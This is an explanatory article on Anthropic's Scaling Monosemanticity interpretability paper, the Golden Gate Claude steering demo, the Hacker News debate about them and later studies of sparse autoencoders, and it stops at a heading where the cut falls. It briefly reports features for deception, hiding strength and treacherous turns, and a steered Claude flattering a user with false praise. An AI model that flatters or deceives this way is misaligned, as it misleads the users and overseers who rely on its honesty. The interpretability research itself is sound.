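# Hacker News on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity paper and the Golden Gate Claude demo, May 2024

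## What did Anthropic publish, and how did it reach Hacker News?

In May 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a paper in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They reported extracting millions of "features" from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Many features matched concepts that people can name, such as a city, a programming error or flattery. Two days later Anthropic opened a public demo, Golden Gate Claude, in which it set one feature so far above its normal level that the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer.

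Readers discussed the work on Hacker News (HN), a link-sharing and discussion forum run by the startup investor Y Combinator. Most of the forum's readers are programmers, and much of what they argued about depends on details of the method.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and the model uses those from the last layer to predict the next token. Anyone with access to the model can print out its activations but would learn very little from reading them. According to *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post accompanying the paper, this is because each concept involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts.

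*Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Someone who sees it activate learns almost nothing about what the model is processing. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A monosemantic unit responds to only one concept, hence the titles of both papers.

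The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A list of 1,000 activations is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, which has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction and represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The slight overlap between directions would do little harm as long as only a few concepts came up at once, and unrelated concepts such as immunology and suspension bridges rarely appear in the same sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the readable units are directions, each a particular mixture of neurons, and the problem is to find them.

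### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, works out how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

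Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $D$ activations for one token, rescaled so that its squared length averages $D$. The features are numbered from $i = 1$ to $F$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activity of feature $i$. $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for that feature, and the dot between the two lists means that we multiply them entry by entry and add the results. $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned constant. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature stays off unless the activations match its weights well enough.

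The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \cdots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of $D$ learned constants. $\mathbf{d}_i$ is another list of $D$ learned numbers that gives the direction of feature $i$ in the model's activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by the activity of its feature, then adds the results and $\mathbf{c}$ together.

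Training adjusts all these weights and constants to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of}\ \Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \cdots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)\Big]$$

The average is over the training data, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, to 5.

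With the first term alone, the SAE could activate thousands of features for every token, and training would not favor readable ones. The penalty grows with activity, so activating a feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction because otherwise the SAE could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and the penalty close to zero.

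The SAE receives only unlabeled activations. People (or other language models) name a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

### What the researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues had tried the method on a single-layer model with 512 neurons in the part they studied. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model, and Anthropic compared the jump in scale to going from "a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn-V".

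Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the model receives and adds to, at a point halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the alternatives and so takes less compute to work with, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the largest means fewer than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the features missed up to about a third of it. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Sonnet.

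The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge came from the largest SAE. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. It also responded to the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE on text alone. Weaker activations included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The team had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including this one, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored high for all four. The researchers had picked these features for being easy to interpret, so the grades do not describe the typical feature, but randomly sampled features also scored well above random neurons. Most features also did not closely match any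 single earlier neuron, since for 82% of those tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

The team examined a feature for code errors more closely. It activated on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python, and on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in ordinary English directions, so it was not a general typo detector. It also activated on division by zero and invalid function inputs. When the team forced the feature's activation up while the model read a correct program, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they forced it down on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

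Other features related to safety. When the researchers turned up a feature for sycophantic praise, the model called a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" "an unmatched genius". The unaltered model pointed out that the saying was old. The researchers also found features for secrecy, manipulation, an AI biding its time and hiding its strength, and treacherous turns, in which an apparently cooperative system betrays its makers. They warned against reading much into the existence of these features, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

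Templeton and colleagues also found features that served as steps in a calculation. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then switched off the active features one by one and measured how much each change weakened the model's preference for Sacramento, the right answer, over Albany. The five features with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which is roughly the chain of facts a person would use. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked.

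Features for related concepts had similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the bridge feature, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. Larger SAEs divided concepts more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

### Clamping, with a small example

The researchers forced a feature up or down by fixing it at a chosen value while the model ran, which is called clamping. Clamping is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, without changing the prompt or retraining the model.

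The arithmetic is simple. Imagine a model with only three activations, and a bridge feature whose direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), a vector of length 1. A question about pretzels produces the activations (4, 1, −3), and the bridge feature stands at zero. Suppose that the highest value it ever reached on ordinary text is 4. Clamping it to ten times that maximum means holding it at 40, and the later layers of the model then receive

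$$(4,\ 1,\ -3) + 40 \times (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8) = (28,\ 1,\ 29)$$

The pretzel question is still present as a vector of length about 5, alongside a push towards the bridge of length 40. Clamping the feature at its ordinary maximum of 4 would have given (6.4, 1, 0.2), a much smaller push. If the user had already mentioned the bridge, so that the feature stood at 3, clamping it to 40 would add only 37 units. Real activation vectors contain far more than three numbers and the proportions differ, but the operation is the same.

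In the paper, Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked, but with the feature clamped, its answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Lower settings were enough for other features. Claude produced a false error message with the code-error feature at three times its maximum, and flattery with the sycophancy feature at five times.

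### Golden Gate Claude

On 23 May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to the altered model by clicking a bridge logo on its chat site. Anthropic described some typical results in its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement did not include the strength of the clamping.

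The programmer and blogger Simon Willison tried the demo and recorded some of its output in *Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024). The first name it suggested for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate", and its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels called for a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks and a gallon of seawater. The demo stayed online for 24 hours.

Anthropic stressed that it had made "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It had not asked the model to play a part, used a system prompt (hidden text that an operator can place before a conversation) to tell Claude to pretend to be a bridge, or fine-tuned the model by training it further on new examples. The distinction matters because a model that talks about bridges after someone has changed one feature gives evidence that the feature has a causal role in what the model writes, whereas a model that does so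 on request shows only that it follows requests. The effects were less precise than the change itself, and extended to unrelated answers such as the pretzel recipe.

### The submissions on Hacker News

Any registered user can submit a link to HN, and other readers can upvote it. Each upvote raises the link's score, which HN counts in points. A link that quickly gains points moves up the front page, where more people see it. Each link also has a comment thread.

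Plushcap, a site that tracks what technology companies publish, keeps a list of HN scores for Anthropic's pages. In April 2026 Plushcap's *Anthropic on HN* had these figures for the two May 2024 pages, for the blog post on the October 2023 study, and for a sequel from March 2025:

| Date | Page | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | *Decomposing language models into understandable components* | 445 |
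| 21 May 2024 | *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* | 198 |
| 23 May 2024 | *Golden Gate Claude* | 169 |
| 27 March 2025 | *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* | 1,072 |

These are modest scores for May 2024. Of the 78 submissions on the list with at least 100 points, the blog post ranks 62nd and the demo 67th. The launch of the Claude 3 models that March had received 1,016 points, and the earlier study of a one-layer toy model had received more than twice as many points as its successor. The comparison may be unfair to the paper, because the list seems to cover only links to Anthropic's own website, and the researchers published the paper on a separate site, Transformer Circuits. Any points for a direct link to the paper would be missing. The arXiv preprint dates only from May 2026, so it played no part in the reception. The list also has no comment counts.

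The main discussion is HN item 40429540, but it is uncertain which link it belonged to. Commenters had read both the blog post and the paper. One quotes the blog post's phrase about what the model is "thinking" before it writes a response, another quotes a sentence from the paper about multilingual features, and a third recommends searching the paper for the word "deplorable". The blog post is perhaps more likely, because it directs readers to the paper, and they could then have quoted both. But HN moderators also merge discussions of the same news, which would produce the same mix of quotations. In a later, unrelated thread, the moderator dang proposed moving most of the comments to the submission where the link had first appeared. Plushcap lists no item numbers, so its figures can't show whether this thread is the 198-point submission.

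The thread survives in a plain-text copy without usernames, scores or reply structure, and some comments may be missing. The copy therefore does not show how many people took part or which comments other users liked. Readers can tell who was answering whom only where one commenter quotes another.

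## What excited commenters about the paper and the demo?

Most of the excitement in the paper thread was about controlling the model. One commenter wrote that it now had "a whole set of buttons you can push", and several people already had specific features they wanted to adjust.

### What people wanted to do with the features

A commenter who was trying to improve AI-written code liked that the researchers had found "a vector specifically for bad code". The commenter planned to use it to generate contrasting examples of secure and insecure programs and "bootstrap the training process". Roughly, this means turning the feature up to collect faulty programs, turning it down to collect better ones, and training a model to prefer the better ones.

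The idea is sensible, but the feature can respond only to faults the model in some way recognizes, so turning it down would not remove a vulnerability the model never learned to detect. Clamping the code-error feature had also made Claude misread a correct program, which is different from writing a faulty one. In its announcement of the demo, Anthropic also mentioned that it could change the strength of features related to "dangerous computer code", which are closer to what this commenter needed.

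Another commenter listed possibilities, including "intensely realistic roleplaying" and shorter prompts, since a user could amplify a feature directly instead of describing the desired behaviour. A clamped feature takes up no space in a conversation, unlike a long system prompt, which the model has to process each time. The commenter wanted to try this at home and asked for someone to "make it a local feature".

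In the same list, the commenter advised readers to search the paper for "deplorable", a word from a passage about a clamped feature for hatred and slurs, in which Claude alternated between racist abuse and disgust at itself for having written it. The commenter thought the passage showed how far people underestimate a model's "ability to appear conscious", and compared it to a half-remembered line from *Westworld*, a television series about lifelike robots, that robots look most human when they suffer.

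Another commenter said Anthropic might be concerned with safety, but they were "much more interested in this as a tool for controllability". They hoped to get rid of "the woke customer service tone" and get less watered-down answers. Safety and controllability are hard to separate in practice, because the same operation that makes a model less bland can also make it less cautious.

The most ambitious proposal was to use features in training. A self-described non-expert imagined amplifying a topic inside Claude and then fine-tuning the model on texts about it, so that more neurons would be "recruited to learn about X". Developers could repeat this at intervals during training to shift what the model knows most about. The commenter asked to hear why the idea was wrong. The proposal goes well beyond the paper, because clamping a feature leaves the model's weights unchanged and has an effect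 only while the clamp is on. The clamping experiments do not show whether training under a clamp would change how a network divides up its capacity.

### An "obsessed" model

Some commenters saw a problem with the buttons. One pointed out that "the prompt itself can trigger the features", so a user who asks the model to mention San Francisco will raise the San Francisco feature without any special access. The same commenter thought a "global equalizer" might reduce drift as a conversation gets longer. Another expected steering to become more refined over the next year or so, but said that "simply flipping it on" would produce "a very 'obsessed' model".

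Golden Gate Claude was such a model. Its submission to HN has 169 points on Plushcap's list, but the comments are not available, so we don't know what HN readers asked it during its 24 hours or what they found funny or disturbing. Reactions from elsewhere can't replace those comments, but they give some idea of what the demo was like. Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird" on his blog. The UCSF NeuroAI Lab's summary, *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), described the model as obsessive and its behaviour as fascinating. Anthropic had warned users that the model might behave in "unexpected—even jarring—ways".

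The pretzel recipe that Willison saved is a good example of the problem. It still has the form of a recipe, with warm chocolate to pour and a drying time, but the cook must first "gently wipe any fog away", and at the end the bridge "will remain accessible for pedestrians". The clamp added the concept to the answer but spoiled the recipe. Anyone who wants to use steering for role-play, tone or shorter prompts needs it to add a concept without spoiling the rest of the answer.

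### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) later measured this trade-off in *AxBench*, which compared SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler ways of altering activations. Their diagram of the procedure uses the Golden Gate Bridge as its example concept. They used existing SAEs for two layers each of two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels.

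The steering test works as follows. The model receives an ordinary instruction that has nothing to do with the concept, and the method under test has to bring the concept in. A second language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three scales: whether the concept is present, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

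$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer with 2 for concept, 2 for fluency and 1 for instruction gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A fluent pretzel recipe full of bridges might get full marks for concept and fluency, but it would score 0 overall if the judge found it useless as a recipe. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others, so the SAEs did not lose merely because the steering was too strong.

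These are the results for five of the twelve methods, averaged over both models:

| Method | How it brings in the concept | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction, which goes before the user's | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one direction, learned from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Adds the average activations for texts with the concept minus those for texts without it | 0.239 |
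| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.165 |

Prompting did better than the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half. Its lead grew with model size, as prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one while the SAE's stayed below 0.2. Difference-in-means, which is little more than subtraction, also outperformed the SAE. SAEs beat four other methods, including one that uses the direction learned by a simple classifier. For all the methods that alter activations, stronger interventions made the model worse at following the instruction.

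Some of the SAEs' poor results may be due to their labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatically written descriptions of features, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns. If a label is wrong, steering with the feature brings in the wrong concept and scores zero. They tried to correct for this by using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering did not improve, scoring 0.157.

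Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that better labels do help. They took posts from eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B was active in each post, then looked for features that were active in posts with a certain tag and inactive in the rest. They discarded features with little effect on the model's output, as well as rare tags, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they clamped each feature as Anthropic had done, choosing a separate strength for each, and ran the AxBench test.

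On several forums, the SAE features now did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model. Prompting with the same labels still did better, but its lead on the concept scale alone had mostly disappeared, so the features now fell short mainly on the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage", and that damage makes it less useful in a product.

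The comparison with LoRA somewhat favours the SAEs, because LoRA's score comes from Wu and colleagues' 500 concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep whichever tags had a well-matched feature. This difference may also explain why choosing features by what they detect worked for Jørgensen and Hansen but not in AxBench, which needed a feature for every concept on its list. An SAE seems to steer fairly well towards concepts for which it happens to have a clean feature, and the Golden Gate Bridge was one of these.

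The results are mixed for the hopes in the HN thread. Replacing a prompt with a feature saves space but usually gives a worse answer, at least in small models. The commenter who noticed that prompts trigger features had part of the explanation, because a prompt can raise the relevant feature without forcing the concept in where it doesn't fit. Whether steering could stop a long conversation from drifting is still open, since AxBench gives the model single instructions and cuts off its answers at 128 tokens. Neither study specifically tested tone or role-play. The hope for better code has some support. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs gave the best available trade-off on the narrow task of stopping a model from using regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns) in its code.

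### "Just fancy autocomplete"

One commenter hoped the paper would be "the nail in the coffin" for two common dismissals, that a language model is "just fancy autocomplete" and that it "doesn't understand what it's saying". Another expected people to keep repeating them regardless of the evidence, because people like to believe their brains run on something magical.

One commenter accepted in a reply that the research had improved people's understanding of models, but not that it showed that the models themselves understood anything. A similar comment said the method "allows us to interpret larger models in an amazing way" but also works on much smaller ones, "as they showed 8 months ago". This is a good argument, because the 2023 study had found readable features in a one-layer model that hardly anyone would credit with understanding, so having such features can't be the test. Someone asked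 what evidence would be enough, and the surviving comments contain no clear answer.

Better evidence comes from what particular features do. The code-error feature worked across programming languages, and Claude used features for California and for capitals to get from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento. These results count against "fancy autocomplete" if the phrase means that a model only learns which words tend to follow which. If it means that the model's output is a prediction of the next token, the phrase is true regardless of what features the model has. The paper shows that predicting tokens can involve abstract concepts and intermediate steps. It has no bearing on whether the model experiences anything, which is what some commenters meant by "understand".

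One commenter had expected something like this from earlier work on transformers, the type of network behind Claude. The commenter wrote that, according to that work, a transformer keeps "a weighted set of possible worlds" that could have produced the text so far. Halfway through a detective story, for example, it would assign weight to several possible culprits, with more on some than others.

### Can something that stops be thinking?

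In a side argument, commenters debated what a model does between prompts. One wrote that an "actual 'thinking machine'" would be constantly running computations on its accumulated experience, whereas a language model "is doing exactly nothing while waiting for the next prompt". Others thought that this described a persistent autonomous agent, not a thinker, or that thinking depends less on timing than on the process. Another comment was that models stop only because they have learned to produce a stop marker and the surrounding software looks for it, which would make the pause a choice by the people who run the model.

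One commenter grew up in the 1980s reading Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who both explain minds in terms of computation. This commenter was surprised that people were sure models don't think, rather than just doubtful, and that they were sure for this reason.

The features don't support either side here, because an SAE reads activations while the model is processing tokens, and there are none between prompts. The objection also assumes that a process which stops cannot have been thinking while it ran, and nobody in the thread defended that assumption. Another commenter complained of seeing this kind of reasoning on HN all the time, where someone declares that anything that thinks must do X, notes that language models don't do X, and concludes that they don't think, without ever showing why X matters.

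A stronger doubt was that a model can only do very limited reasoning because it applies a fixed number of steps to produce each token. That is true of a single token, but each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a long answer involves many more steps than a short one. Someone else used psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive "system 1" thinking and slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking, and rated the models of 2024 better than people at the first and no good at the second. Another commenter warned against defining true reasoning so narrowly that most human thought would not qualify.

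Commenters also disagreed about whether language models have goals. One said they don't, because a model is "just a machine optimized to minimize training errors". Another countered that people usually want something when they speak, so a system trained to imitate them can pick up "implicit goals". This commenter added that living things try to survive even though DNA contains no explicit goal to do so.

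### The demo in later arguments

HN users have kept using Anthropic's results in these disputes. In spring 2025, TeMPOraL (2025) replied to a user who had denied that a model's words refer to any internal concepts. TeMPOraL wrote "I can't believe we're still going over this" and pointed out that Anthropic had located specific concepts in a network more than a year earlier and could now trace and suppress them. TeMPOraL answered "I don't know" to the question of whether models can therefore explain their own behaviour.

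The demo came up that August, when Philpax (2025) submitted the essay *Do we understand how neural networks work?* KingMob, a former neuroscientist, was reminded of the search for the "grandmother" neuron, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. KingMob wrote that brain stimulation has linked certain neurons to certain outputs, but that much knowledge is spread widely, making the brain "a mix of specialization and redundancy". The comparison fits, with the caveat that the bridge feature is a direction across many neurons, not a single cell.

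Another user, ninetyninenine, took the demo as evidence that people don't understand how these models work. The user noted that scientists can cause intense pleasure by putting electrodes into the brain's reward centres, and wrote that "the whole golden gate bridge thing is exactly that". Someone disturbs the network and gets a "semi predictable output", but still doesn't know what is going on. Anthropic had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, writing in its announcement that being able to find and alter features had made it more confident that it was "beginning to understand how large language models really work".

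Both readings go a little too far. An electrode that reliably produces pleasure does show what that part of the brain contributes, and there was further evidence for what the bridge feature represents, since the ordinary text that activated it most strongly was nearly all about the bridge. But knowing what one feature does is far from enough to predict the model's behavior. A theorist in the same thread, hodgehog11, wrote that interpretability tools give "a local picture", which doesn't help predict what a model is likely to do before running it.

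The thread's longest argument was over whether people "understand" AI models, and its two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about how to summarize them. The user sirwhinesalot insisted that "we know exactly how they work", because people built these systems and know the training algorithm, but granted that nobody understands the features a network learns. Another user, ninetyninenine, thought those features were nearly all that mattered, and argued that if people really understood models, they could edit the weights to remove false answers.

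The pattern was similar in April 2026, after *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When dnw (2026) posted Anthropic's summary to HN, kirykl replied that the technology they were discovering "is called 'Language'". People designed language to carry emotions between them, and on this view any emotion a reader gets from a model still comes from the words. That is a fair point about the reader's feelings, but it does not explain how a network that learned from those words came to have internal representations of the emotions they describe.

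## What did the skeptics doubt, and were they right?

Some other commenters in the paper thread thought the research itself wasn't very new, and one asked whether the features were in the model at all. A few comments also relate to whether the work would make AI safer.

### "Mundane in the ML/LLM world"

One commenter summarized the paper in four steps: use dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs), find abstract features, find similar ones by distance, and turn them up and down. The commenter said this "sounds mundane in the ML/LLM world", but added that simple ideas had led to significant advances before. Another comment pointed to a 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, and suggested search terms for more work on activations. Someone also thought earlier work by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was quite different. Karpathy had looked at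 single cells in small networks of an older type, and his results had been hard to reproduce in large transformers.

The method was indeed familiar. Robert AIZI, who had trained SAEs, wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the design looked almost identical to what Anthropic and his own team had used eight months earlier. The main change was size. Bricken and colleagues had mostly used eight features for each number in the activations, and AIZI estimated that even the smallest SAE for Sonnet had at least 30.

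Steering wasn't new either, and researchers had long used linear probes to detect concepts in activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training one requires labelled examples of each concept, whereas one SAE produces millions of features without labels, including some that nobody thought to look for.

Templeton and colleagues thought sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might fail on a large model, either for practical engineering reasons or because large models operate differently. But the training loss fell predictably as the team used more compute, roughly following a power law, which helped them choose the SAE's size and training length before an expensive run. Larger SAEs did have a higher share of "dead" features, which never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest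 SAE and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features out of 34 million.

The commenter was right about the method, but the successful test on a commercial model was new. Few people outside Anthropic could have run the test, because it required access to Sonnet's activations.

### Reading tea leaves

One commenter raised a deeper doubt, asking whether the features were "always there, learnt by training", or whether researchers were "drawing order from chaos". The commenter suggested that we may be "reading tea leaves and seeing what we want to see". The worry is reasonable, because an SAE produces a list of features for any activations it receives, whether or not the model uses them, and the people who name the features are good at finding patterns.

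Another commenter thought it "trivially true" that multilingual features exist, since anyone who finds separate features for a concept in two languages can combine them and call the result multilingual. But the researchers didn't combine features. Each feature has a single direction, so it can only help rebuild the activations for both languages if the model represents the concept similarly in both.

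The question also led to an argument about mind maps. One commenter thought that if two people each mapped three million items, which items ended up next to each other would be largely arbitrary. Another expected the maps to converge because both people are describing the same world, and thought that a space with 20,000 dimensions has room for every relationship anyway. Someone replied that such analogies were "poetics". Someone else asked what counts as a fish, doubting that even everyday categories have fixed boundaries.

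The obvious answer to the tea-leaves objection is that clamping works. The commenter who raised it anticipated this answer, and suggested that if clamping a feature changes the output in an understandable way, it may not matter what the feature "really" is. Templeton and colleagues went further and called their steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. They had named each feature from texts where it was active, then clamped it where it was inactive, so the result could have proved them wrong. One feature, for example, activated on functions that add numbers. The team clamped it while Claude evaluated a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and Claude answered 3, explaining that the function returned the sum.

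This is good evidence that the feature has something to do with addition, but it is weaker evidence that the SAE has divided up the activations as the model does. Take the imaginary model with three activations again, where the bridge feature had the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose the model itself represents the bridge by the direction (0, 0, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, so the SAE is close but wrong. Clamping the feature from zero to 40 adds

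$$40 \times (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8) = (24,\ 0,\ 32)$$

The model still gets a push of 32 units towards its representation of the bridge, along with 24 units of something else. It would probably talk about the bridge, and the researchers would conclude that they had found the right feature.

### How well do the names fit?

Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum also reveals little about what the feature does at ordinary levels. AIZI looked at Anthropic's plot of how Claude 3 Opus had graded texts that activated the bridge feature, and wrote that the median grade was "irrelevant". He compared naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid", because only very strong activations were clearly about the bridge, and he estimated by eye that these made up less than 10% of the total.

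This matters if someone wants to use features as alarms. A system that shuts down whenever the code-error feature is active would give many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors. However, someone replying to AIZI argued that strong activations should count for more, because removing them damages the model's predictions more than removing weak ones. Templeton and colleagues also expected very weak activations to mean little, and had found that rounding them down to zero made features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is therefore a fair name for what the feature does when strongly active, and Golden Gate Claude needed only strong activation.

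The features' names can also be too broad. For Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each of four concepts from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The features for neuroscience, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly didn't activate, even on snippets Claude rated 9 or 10 out of 10. One snippet about nerve fibres regrowing in the central nervous system got a 10 for neuroscience, but the neuroscience feature didn't activate on any token. Other features covered some of the gaps, including one that tended to activate near the word "brain". The model's knowledge of a topic seems to be spread over several features, each narrower than its name suggests.

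### Random models and random starts

If SAEs found the same kind of features in a network that had learned nothing, the tea-leaves objection would be much stronger. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then described a sample of the features and used each description to judge which tokens had activated that feature.

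In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. This is probably because text already has a lot of structure, and even a random network preserves some of it. For example, the same word keeps producing similar activations, so an SAE can easily learn a feature for it. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

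But the trained models' features were more abstract. In the random networks, features usually responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens from layer to layer. A random network could hardly produce Claude's bridge feature, which responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. The study gives good reason to distrust average interpretability scores, but it doesn't show that the bridge feature is an illusion.

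Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested something closer to the mind-map argument. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the open model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Among nine SAEs trained on a smaller model, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

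SAEs of the type Anthropic used were more stable, and earlier studies of small ones had found that over 90% of features recurred. But overlap fell as SAEs got larger, and Anthropic's were far larger than any in this study, so it is unclear how many of Claude's features would recur in a second run. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way, among several possible ones, to divide up the activations, which is close to what the commenter who asked about fish was suggesting.

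*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features to see how many they would find. In the more realistic test, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three types found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the best found 43%. Anthropic's SAEs were of a different type, but explaining at least 65% of the variance doesn't guarantee that they found the right features.

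The same team then trained SAEs on real models while keeping parts of each SAE at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of precise edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The editing scores weaken the argument from clamping, because they show that successful edits don't require fully learned features. But some of the restricted SAEs could still learn quite a lot. One version kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, so the direction could have a learned component of up to 0.6 of its length, the same ratio as the 24 out of 40 in the bridge example.

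Some suspected artefacts have also turned out to be real. Researchers had wondered whether features active on more than a tenth of all tokens were a by-product of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) links some of them to information that models track, such as a token's position.

The commenter who mentioned tea leaves was therefore wrong if they meant that SAEs find only what people want to see. But it was a mistake to assume that the model contains one correct list of features and that an SAE will recover it.

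### Would it make AI safer?

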